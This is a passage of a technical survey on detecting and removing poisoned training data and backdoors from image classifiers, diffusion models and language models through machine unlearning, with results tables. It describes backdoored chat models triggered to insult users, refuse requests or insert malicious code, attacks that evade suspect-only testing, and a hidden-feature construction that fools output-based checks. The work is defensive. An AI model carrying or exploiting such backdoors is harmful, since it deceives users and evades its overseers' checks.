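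The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which 10% to 100% were identified. The middle column compares each repaired model with one retrained without any of the poisoned images.

| Method | Poison corrected | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 |
| Exact retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.68 |
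| Dampening with Potion's search | 87.5% | −3.76 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 |

On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141 seconds. When Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion with only one poisoned image identified, it corrected 68% of the poison on average, though results varied widely between runs. The original dampening method corrected none.

### Poison without a common pattern

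Potion was the best available method for removing triggers in 2024, but it depends on the poison having a pattern. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) describe corrupted data by how regular it is, as well as by how much of it has been identified. Images with the same trigger are highly regular, cats and dogs with swapped labels are less so, and random wrong labels are hardly regular at all. A network learns regular poison as a general rule, so a few leftover samples can restore that rule for every input. It memorises random errors one by one, and missing one does little harm beyond the mislabelled sample.

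Fine-tuning on the training set will bring some poison back, so REM is designed to control where in the network it goes. The method adds new neurons to the trained model, unlearns the forget set in the old ones, and then fine-tunes the enlarged network on all the training data. Every sample passes through all the old neurons and some of the new ones, and all samples in the forget set share the same new ones. These shared neurons take up the poison, including poison from samples that nobody identified. Finally, the owner deletes the new neurons. In one test with half the triggered images identified, the old part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted images before the repair and about 10% after it.

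The next table averages over all three kinds of corruption and ten identified fractions on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 corrupted images.

| Method | Correct on the corrupted images | Correct on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Exact retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's low figures come from the irregular corruptions, where it damaged so many parameters that the model lost much of its ability. Using Potion would be a serious risk for an owner who doesn't know what kind of poison is in the data.

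Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need no forget set and no training data, but the owner must know the trigger. They put it on a small set of other images, give these the attacker's label, and fine-tune the poisoned model on them so that the backdoor gets stronger. The change in the parameters shows roughly which direction the backdoor lies in. The owner then moves the original model the opposite way:

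$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - a\,(\theta_{\text{stronger}} - \theta)$$

The multiplier $a$ is the smallest value that lowers the attack success rate on the small set to 1%. In tests on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, with 2% to 20% of the training images poisoned, the method averaged 90.3 on a score that multiplies accuracy by the share of failed attacks, compared with 94.5 for a clean model and 54.5 for Potion. At the higher poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, Potion stopped the attack but left the model about 10% accurate, no better than guessing. The subtraction worked less well on swapped and random labels in networks without pretraining, which seem to keep what they learn from clean data less separate from what they learn from corrupted data.

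### Estimating one sample's influence

A model owner who has seen the backdoor work but has not identified any poisoned samples needs to trace them first. Influence functions can do this without removing any data, by estimating how much a single training sample contributed to a given output.

Let $z$ be a training sample and $z_t$ a test input paired with the label that the model gave it. Removing $z$ would shift the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$, much as in the Newton update. The loss on the test input would change by about this shift multiplied by its own gradient:

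$$\text{influence}(z, z_t) = \nabla\ell(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

A positive value means that the model would become less sure of its answer without $z$.

The one-weight spam filter from earlier shows how accurate the estimate is. It trains on 12 emails and gives every email a 75% probability of being spam. Suppose it has just blocked a legitimate email. The gradient is −0.25 for both the mislabelled training email and the blocked email when labelled "spam", and the curvature is 2.25. The estimated influence is therefore $0.25 \times 0.25 / 2.25 \approx 0.028$, while retraining without the mislabelled email would raise the blocked email's loss under that label by 0.031.

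The eight genuine spam emails have the same influence as the mislabelled one because they support the answer "spam" just as much. Influence measures how much a sample supports an answer, and harmless samples can support a wrong answer. Influence estimates for deep networks are also less accurate because they have to approximate the Hessian.

### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, separate poison from harmless support by looking at how the scores change. They start from one test image on which the attack has worked:

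1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the model's wrong answer.
2. Give the test image a random label and blur it, rotate it or change its colours. Compute all the influences again and subtract the old ones.
3. Repeat this with other random labels and distortions.
4. Flag a training sample if its influence drops sharply in nearly every repetition.

The changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so poisoned samples lose influence each time. Clean samples show no consistent trend. (Li and colleagues print the influence formula with a minus sign, which would reverse the directions they report.)

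They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against three attacks: a visible patch used as a trigger, an invisible pattern spread over the whole image, and Witches' Brew, the targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues. Between 0.25% and 1% of the training images were poisoned. After they retrained the model without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of dataset and attack. The next best methods, including plain influence scores, achieved this in three.

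| Attack | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Poison found, CIFAR-100 | Precision, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Invisible pattern | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Precision was low. For the invisible pattern on CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. Plain influence scores would have flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set. Retraining and fine-tuning worked well despite the clean images flagged by mistake. Dampening and Scrub also removed the poison, but the model lost accuracy because they erased what it had learned from those clean images. Precision improved when the method had more affected test images to work from, rising from 49% with one to 67% with five on a dataset of larger images, a tenth of which were poisoned.

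In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, the method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images ended the attack completely. When Li and colleagues removed the 403 it had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. So whether retraining works depends on which poisoned images are known, as well as on α. Finding the most harmful fifth can be enough, though a random fifth may not help. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the flagged set also included about 2,900 clean images that may have helped the attack.

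A known poisoned training image is a much worse starting point for finding poison than an affected test image. When Li and colleagues started from a poisoned training image on CIFAR-10, the method found 8.4% of the poison and the attack was as effective as before.

### Estimates and actual removals

KARMA's search started from thousands of emails with verified labels, whereas Delta-Influence needs only one affected input. The owner must know that the attack caused the model's answer, but doesn't need to know the correct label. This suits backdoors, which may be discovered through a single incident. However, if the training data contain two unrelated backdoors, an example of one is unlikely to help find the other.

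KARMA requires more than influence scores do, but it measures an effect that they only predict. To check a prediction, the owner has to unlearn the flagged samples and try the affected input again. Such checks take a lot of computation in language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, reports that validating the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

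### Tracing poison in language models

Influence functions have done badly on backdoors in language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* tests them on the same 5,000 fine-tuning examples as its own tracing method, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the 250 examples with the highest influence scores, between 4% and 6% were poisoned, about what random selection would give, since 5% of the data were poisoned. The paper's explanation is that one example's effect is spread thinly over billions of parameters, and that short responses have larger gradients whatever they contain.

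The paper's own method compares internal states. For each example, it combines the model's state at the end of the prompt with the gradient that shows how this kind of state should change to produce the first word of the response. At least 99.7% of its 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. In a related test on harmful training data, it took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. However, the backdoor was easy to match because every poisoned prompt began with the same two letters. The experiments also measured only the ranking, without removing the samples and retraining.

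Gradient methods have become fast enough for much larger datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute gradients only in the last four blocks of a language model and compress them heavily. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors. They were looking for ordinary data that weakens a model's safety training rather than planted poison. In one test, they trained a model on insecure code, then compared the gradients of its harmful answers with those of the insecure code and of similar secure code. A random insecure example ranked closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one 60% of the time in one model and 87% in another.

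Even the better figure would not be enough to find a small attack. If the method ranked planted samples equally well, an average poisoned sample would still rank below about 13.5% of the clean ones, or some 127,000 examples. Reddy and colleagues removed the top-ranked 20% of their dataset, which made the resulting models up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safety training. Such a crude cut can help against a problem spread across many samples, but a backdoor may survive if a few hundred poisoned samples remain in the dataset.

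Testing the leftover suspects separately can also mislead the owner. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own but reliably planted one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, so only the trigger can explain the odd behaviour. If an owner fine-tunes a fresh model on the suspects alone, sees no backdoor and puts them back into the training set, this could therefore restore the attack.

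## Approximate unlearning in backdoored generative models

The owner of a backdoored language model or image generator often can't afford to retrain it, and certificates with a useful ε cover only small networks or single layers. The remaining option is approximate unlearning, without a proof that the poisoned data's influence is gone. The owner trains the existing model a little further or edits some of its parameters, then checks whether the trigger still works.

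### What the trigger changes

A language model writes one token at a time and picks each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A backdoor changes these distributions whenever the trigger is in the text. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant three behaviours in chat models that the trigger activates: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request and adding a malicious line to code. The attacker chooses the type of response, but the exact words usually vary with the prompt.

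A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. In training, the algorithm mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \gamma_t x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture. The step number $t$ sets the proportions, and at high $t$ the mixture is almost pure noise. To generate a picture, the model repeatedly predicts the noise and subtracts part of it. The prompt affects every prediction through cross-attention, a mechanism that links each word to regions of the picture.

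When the prompt contains a trigger, the backdoor steers these predictions towards the attacker's picture. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies one trigger that makes Stable Diffusion put a patch in the top left corner of every picture, and another that makes every picture black and white. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that replace one object with another, so that a prompt for a dog produces a zebra. Some attackers edit a few parameters directly, without using training data. Such a backdoor has no forget set, so an owner can't remove it by unlearning samples.

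Most prompts have many acceptable answers, so a repair has no single right output to restore. Each method needs a substitute target, which may be the model's own output without the trigger, the actual continuation of a real text, or any output other than the one the attacker wanted.

Bouger and colleagues measure the attack success rate differently for each behaviour. They use a language detector for a switch to French, an exact-text search for a fixed sentence, and a sentiment classifier for positive text. A clean model sometimes writes positive text too, so even a perfect repair would not bring the rate for that backdoor to zero.

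### Removed influence and suppressed behaviour

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two aims that researchers working on generative models often confuse: removing the effect of particular training data from the parameters, and suppressing certain content in the outputs. Achieving the first does not guarantee the second, since a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him.

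Removing the poison's influence from a backdoored model almost certainly removes the backdoor behaviour too, because a model trained only on clean data has not been taught to respond to the attacker's arbitrary trigger. However, a model may stop responding to the trigger while the poisoned samples still affect it in other ways. For example, if the same attacker also planted a second trigger, it may still work after the first is suppressed.

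The methods below differ in what the owner must have: the poisoned samples, the trigger, or neither.

### Raising the loss on known poison

An owner who has the poisoned samples can use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set $F$, while a second term keeps it low on the retain set $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\ell(x;\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\ell(x;\theta)$$

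Chapagain and colleagues give this formula for text classifiers. It also works for a language model if $\ell$ is the loss on the tokens that follow the trigger.

The subtracted term can grow without limit. The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, so every halving of $p$ improves the objective by the same 0.69, whether $p$ falls from 80% to 40% or from one in a million to one in two million. Training can therefore keep changing the parameters long after the probability of the attacker's output has become negligible, and these changes can damage the model's other behavior. The owner has to stop training early or limit the size of the subtracted term.

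The formula also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Suppose a language model has learned to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after a trigger, and gives "MY" a probability of 90%, "My" 5% and all ordinary continuations together 5%. As in a classifier, lowering the score of "MY" raises the probability of the most likely alternative most, which here is "My". The model may then write "My name is Bob" and pass a test that searches only for the all-caps version.

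A few hundred steps of gradient ascent on the poisoned samples take far less computation than retraining without them. But a retrained model would be unaffected by those samples, whereas gradient ascent raises the model's loss on them. This suppresses the backdoor behaviour, and how much of the poison's influence it removes depends on when the model's owner stops.

### The SISS loss for diffusion models

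Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, start from the loss that retraining would minimise. If the training set $D$ has $n$ images and $k$ of them are in the forget set, the average loss on the retain set is

$$L_R(\theta) = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_D(\theta) - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_F(\theta),$$

which is the loss on everything minus the share that belongs to the forget set. Written this way, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set already contains an ascent term. The term is tiny when $k$ is small. If 1% of the images are to go, its weight is about 0.01.

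Computing both terms normally takes two passes through the network, one for a noisy training image and one for a noisy forget image. SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores) uses one noisy image $m$ for both. The algorithm picks a training image $x$ and a forget image $a$, and makes $m$ by adding noise to $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $x$ otherwise. If $q(m\mid x)$ is the probability density of getting $m$ from $x$, the density of $m$ overall is

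$$q_\lambda(m) = (1-\lambda)\,q(m\mid x) + \lambda\,q(m\mid a)$$

The loss is the average, over many such draws, of

$$\frac{n}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m\mid x)}{q_\lambda(m)}\left\|\frac{m-\gamma_t x}{\sigma_t}-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\|^2 \;-\; (1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,\frac{q(m\mid a)}{q_\lambda(m)}\left\|\frac{m-\gamma_t a}{\sigma_t}-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(m,t)$ is the network's prediction, and $(m-\gamma_t x)/\sigma_t$ is the noise that would have turned $x$ into $m$. The ratios correct for using the same $m$ in both terms. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and little noise, an $m$ made from $a$ is very unlikely to have come from $x$, so the ratios for $x$ and $a$ are close to 0 and 2, and the step mostly raises the loss on $a$. With a lot of noise, $m$ could have come from either image, so both ratios are close to 1 and both terms affect the step. The number $s$ strengthens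 the ascent term.

Alberti and colleagues call SISS the first method to unlearn data from diffusion models with theoretical guarantees. They prove that for $s = 0$ the expected gradient equals that of fine-tuning on the retain set. This shows that the shared image introduces no bias, but it doesn't show that the model forgets anything, and fine-tuning on the retain set forgets slowly. In the experiments $s$ is above zero, so the expected loss becomes

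$$L_R(\theta) - s\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_F(\theta),$$

whose solution is no longer that of retraining. A further proof covers this case. If the ascent gradient is shorter than the retain gradient, sufficiently small steps still lower the loss on the retain set. Alberti and colleagues keep the ratio at about 10%. The proof protects the model's quality, and they acknowledge that only the experiments show unlearning.

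The first experiment used a model trained on 30,000 photographs of celebrities and unlearned six faces, one at a time. It measured memorization by partly covering each photograph with noise, having the model reconstruct it, and computing a similarity score. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.36 after 60 steps of SISS, with no loss of image quality by the usual measure. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the score at 0.87. Pure gradient ascent lowered it to 0.02 but ruined the model.

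In the second experiment, a model of handwritten digits had also learned a T-shirt, which made up 1% of its training images.

| Method | Steps | T-shirts among generated images | How unlikely the model finds the T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Exact retraining | 117,500 | 0% | 6.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 300 | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| SISS | 300 | 0% | 8.09 |

SISS took about 390 times fewer steps than retraining. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood, and Alberti and colleagues count a higher value as stronger unlearning. Compared with retraining, SISS overshot, because the repaired model assigns the T-shirt a lower likelihood than a model never trained on one does. SISS removed the output, but this lower likelihood is still a trace of the data.

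The third experiment used Stable Diffusion and 45 prompts that make it reproduce a training image. A run counted as a success if, at the end, none of 16 generated pictures matched the memorised image and quality had stayed above a set level throughout. SISS succeeded for nearly 90% of the prompts. A typical run took about half an hour, but the researchers first had to reword prompts by hand until the model also produced some pictures that were not memorised, which served as the retain set.

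None of these experiments involved a backdoor. A memorised picture is one output, whereas a backdoor affects any prompt that contains the trigger. Each Stable Diffusion run worked on a single prompt, so the tests don't show whether unlearning some poisoned caption-picture pairs would stop the trigger from working in captions the attacker never wrote.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReTrack* that ascent terms bias the model away from the retrained solution. Their method also adds noise to a forget image, but then trains the network to turn the result into one of the ten most similar images in the retain set. The output remains realistic, and the correction needed is small. After 50 steps on the digits, none of 50,000 generated images was a T-shirt, compared with 0.05% for SISS. After 40 steps on celebrity faces, the similarity score was 0.41 for ReTrack and 0.50 for SISS.

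These tests also used only memorised images. If the owner has found only some of the poison, the images most similar to a poisoned picture may be other poisoned pictures still in the retain set, and ReTrack would then train the model to produce those.

### Copying the model's own clean output

An owner who knows the trigger doesn't need the poisoned samples. A backdoored model works normally without the trigger, so its own clean output can serve as the target. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues use this fact to repair Stable Diffusion, without the original training data or a clean copy of the model. Training a model to match its own outputs in this way is called self-distillation:

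1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and record its noise prediction $P$ and its cross-attention maps $M$. Each map shows how strongly one word affects each region of the picture.
2. Give it the same prompt with the trigger added, and record $P'$ and $M'$.
3. Adjust the parameters to bring the triggered results closer to the clean ones, by lowering

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}(P',P) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(M',M)$$

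MSE is the mean squared difference, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, which trains only the attention maps, the patch remained in every test picture.

The trigger words have no attention map in the clean prompt, so the researchers had to make up a target for them. They tried random noise, which spreads the trigger's attention over the whole picture; a black image, which reduces it to zero; and the map of a random word. People then looked at the pictures generated from 100 triggered prompts and counted those without the attacker's patch or style.

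| Method | Patch removed | Black-and-white style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the original images with triggered prompts | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure, an earlier method for removing ideas from a model | 20% | 59% |
| Self-distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| With random noise as the trigger's map | 100% | 85% |
| With a black image as the trigger's map | 98% | 93% |
| With a random word's map | 45% | 76% |

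The headline results of 100% and 93% therefore come from two variants. An owner who doesn't know the type of backdoor would do best with the black image. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. Automatic image-quality scores were slightly higher after the repair.

The method also worked when the owner knew only part of the trigger. The full trigger was "New Trigger". Training with "New" alone removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training with "Trigger" alone removed it from 95%.

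The repair took 75 passes through its training data, compared with 200 for training on the original images. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues do not report a running time or compare the method with retraining, but it fine-tunes only the denoising network of an existing model.

A backdoor is harder to remove when its trigger has a meaning of its own. Wang and colleagues warn that if the attacker has made "dog" produce a zebra, breaking that link can also erase the ordinary meaning of "dog" from the model. In self-distillation, the clean prompt would be the prompt without the trigger, so the target for "a dog on a beach" would be an empty beach, and the model would learn to leave out the dog.

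Chapagain and colleagues apply the same principle to text classifiers, including some built on language models with about seven billion parameters. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for a text with and without the trigger. If this divergence is at most $\kappa$, no output's probability can differ by more than $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ between the two versions. A divergence of 0.02 thus limits the trigger's effect to 10 percentage points on that text. They state that this does not guarantee deletion, since training reduces the divergence only for the triggers and texts it uses. The same is true of self-distillation in image models, which suppresses the backdoor by training the model to treat a triggered prompt like a clean one. Its loss does not involve the data that planted the backdoor.

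### Training a language model to ignore a trigger

Bouger and colleagues use real text as their target. They insert the trigger into ordinary web pages after 25 to 50 words and leave the rest of each page unchanged.

They tested this on six models with roughly one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Their eight backdoors make a model write in French or German, write positive or negative text, use all capitals or all lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. In most cases they planted the backdoors by training a finished model for 50 more steps, but Gaperon's developers had already planted its two language backdoors during pretraining.

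Removing one backdoor took 20 steps, each with 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. About 205 of the texts, or one in a hundred, contained the trigger. For a model with eight billion parameters, retraining on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1,900 times as much computation.

The targeted backdoor stopped working, and often others did too. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. To rule out ordinary forgetting, Bouger and colleagues trained a control model for the same 20 steps on text without any triggers. All its backdoors kept working, so the suppression of other backdoors came from learning to ignore a trigger.

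The fixed sentences were an exception, because they stayed almost fully effective when other backdoors were removed. Removing a fixed sentence, however, weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

To explain the pattern, they compared how each removal changes the model's internal activations. For a backdoor $b$, they feed the model texts with its trigger and measure the average change $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ in each component $\ell$ of the network. The distance between the removal of another backdoor $b'$ and the removal of $b$ itself is

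$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\right|$$

The success rate of $b$ fell as this distance shrank during training, with rank correlations of roughly 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 in Gaperon. A backdoor stayed fully active until the distance reached a threshold, and then its success rate collapsed. A model's owner can't use the distance to check for unknown backdoors, because computing it requires knowing the trigger of $b$ and having already removed $b$.

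Bouger and colleagues propose using the spread as a defence. The owner would deliberately plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. Gaperon provides the closest test. Removing the lower-case backdoor planted by the researchers weakened the language backdoors left over from pretraining. Planting and removing together take about 294 million tokens, still more than 500 times less than retraining an eight-billion-parameter model.

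However, all the triggers in the main experiments were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. This result is hard to interpret because the two backdoors were already only weakly linked before the trigger was changed. An attacker who knows about the defence could also choose a backdoor whose removal requires quite different changes.

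Removing the backdoors did little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the larger Llama model scored 62.6% with its backdoors and between 62.1% and 62.7% after the various removals. Planting the backdoors did more harm to some models. The smaller Qwen model fell from 60.3% to 54.0%, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to the extra training on web text. An owner who plants backdoors as a defence could suffer the same loss.

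This method also suppresses a behaviour. The suppression spreads to triggers it did not target, but which backdoors it reaches depends on how similar they are inside the model.

### Repair without samples or trigger

Wang and colleagues' method for diffusion models requires the owner to have identified at least one triggered prompt that someone has submitted, but not to know which part of it is the trigger. The method compares the model's noise predictions at successive steps. The difference between them follows a stable pattern for clean prompts but jumps at particular steps for triggered ones. The owner then writes variations of the suspicious prompt and fine-tunes the model only at those steps, using a reference model. Across five attacks, this made an average of 98.5% of triggered prompts harmless, with a mild loss of image quality.

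Li and Kim first looked at where a backdoor sits in a chat model with seven billion parameters. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention layers, but disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLP layers. It was also stored redundantly. They had to undo the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers to stop it, and it survived when they shuffled the changes between layers.

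From this they infer that different backdoors rely on similar machinery, which an owner can locate by planting some of their own:

1. Make two copies of the suspicious model. Fine-tune one on 500 clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus versions with an invented trigger and behaviour.
2. Subtract the parameters of the first copy from those of the second. Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, so it largely cancels out, and the difference $\Delta_i$ shows what learning a new backdoor changed.
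3. Repeat this six times with different data, triggers and behaviours.
4. Give each channel $j$ (one internal feature of an MLP layer, with its weights) the score

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\big\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\big\}$$

5. Reset the channels with the highest scores to random values, and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

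The first term of the score is large for channels that change a lot, and the second is large for channels that change in the same direction each time. The owner resets 3% of the channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter model. If the backdoor is in an adapter, the owner instead zeroes 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP changes.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five attacks in the first five rows. The code backdoors had one attack each. (Li and Kim's printed averages contain small arithmetic errors, so these come from their individual results.)

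| Model and planted behaviour | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B, insults | 57.8% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
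| Code Llama 7B, malicious code | 67.4% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Code Llama 13B, malicious code | 76.3% | 71.2% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Some of the insult averages are low before repair because two of the five attacks had barely worked. The weakest result is for refusals in the larger Llama model, where more than a quarter of triggered prompts still got a refusal after the full-model repair.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning uses the same 200 examples and normal learning rates. The strong results reported for CROW, a rival method, used an unusually high learning rate. Li and Kim found that ordinary fine-tuning at that rate also substantially reduced the attack success rate.

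The repair had a modest effect on quality. With the insult backdoor, the smaller Llama model scored 3.5 for conversation, compared with 6.3 for a clean model, and the full-model repair raised its score to 5.7. MMLU fell from 46.7% to 44.0%. The repaired model solved 17.6% of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.6% for the backdoored model and 23.0% for the clean model. The adapter repair did better on both tests, scoring 46.8% on MMLU and 20.9% on the mathematics problems.

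The computation is small compared with retraining. One pass through the data for all six pairs covers 9,000 short examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, five passes would process about 45 million tokens. Retraining a seven-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter would process 140 billion.

Resetting channels erases everything they contained, including some of the poison's influence. But the owner selects the channels by studying other backdoors, and any effects of the poisoned data on the remaining 92% or 97% stay in the model. Resetting is again suppression, though it changes the parameters more directly than further training does.

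The method does not require knowing the trigger, but it does require a good guess about the behaviour the backdoor causes. When Li and Kim selected channels using backdoors that cause insults, the repair also worked against insults caused by other triggers. Against a backdoor that causes refusals, it reduced the attack success rate only from 98.8% to 84.3%. A model owner who cannot guess the attacker's goal would have to cover many types of behaviour.

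The repair's settings are also hard to choose. In Mistral, the adapter repair had to suppress eight attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, as well as reset MLP channels. When it suppressed only two heads, 53% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 8% when it suppressed all eight. Li and Kim recommend tuning the share of channels for each model and task, but an owner without the trigger can't test which settings work.

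## Does approximate unlearning remove the effect of poison?

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how much influence poisoned samples still have after approximate unlearning. The conditions favoured unlearning, because the forget set contained every poisoned sample and nothing else. They tested eight methods on an image classifier and a language model, using four kinds of poison. No method removed the effects of all four, and some lowered the model's accuracy more than the attack had.

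### What loss and membership tests miss

A retrained model can still classify deleted samples correctly, so high loss on the forget set can be a sign of failure, especially when the poison has correct labels. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, quantify this for a forget set $F$ chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen these samples, so they are like test data to it:

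$$P\big(|\text{accuracy on test data} - \text{accuracy on } F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 samples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%.

Membership inference examines the poisoned samples themselves, but the harm appears on other inputs, such as the attacker's target photo or a prompt with the trigger. The standard attack is also insensitive. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen samples, it recognised hardly more than 1% of the poisoned samples even before unlearning, so a method could pass the test without changing the model.

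Different membership attacks can also give conflicting results for the same model. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods using five such attacks. After a method called Bad Teacher had unlearned 1,000 images, an attack based on the model's confidence classed all of them as unseen, while one based on whether the model's answers were correct classed only 0.4% as unseen. For a retrained model, the figures were 13.7% and 6.6%.

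*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that data are gone. Given any model that passes such a test, one can add all the internal features of the original poisoned model to one of its hidden layers. If these features connect to the output with weights of zero, every output stays the same, but the old information is still inside. Such a model behaves safely until someone trains it further.

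### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

Three of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested continue training on the retain set. One trains all the layers, another does so with added noise, and the third trains only the last three. A fourth retrains the last three layers from scratch. The others are gradient ascent, NegGrad+ (which combines ascent with ordinary training on the retain set), Scrub and Selective Synaptic Dampening.

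Each method could use up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. The researchers call this generous, because for a large model that is still a lot of compute. The image classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The language model was a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. In most tests, 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data was poisoned.

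Indiscriminate poisoning tries to lower accuracy on everything. The table gives the classifier's test accuracy after each repair had used its full 10%.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Exact retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training, all layers | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Scrub | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training, last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
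| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% |

Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance level. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Scrub failed completely against this attack, but by their figures it recovered about half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and three-quarters with 1,250. They put no limit on how much the attack could change each image, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

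The targeted poisoning experiments used the attack of Geiping and colleagues. It worked on only about 29 of 100 randomly chosen target images, so a repair could be tested only on those. Training the classifier further, or retraining its last three layers, kept it accurate but did little or nothing to weaken the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack but lowered test accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

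The backdoor made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer for any review that contained the word "Disney", which appeared in 355 training reviews. None of the six methods tested on GPT-2 removed the backdoor. Retraining the last three layers left the measured attack success rate at 100% and reduced accuracy to zero, probably because it ruined the model's ability to generate text.

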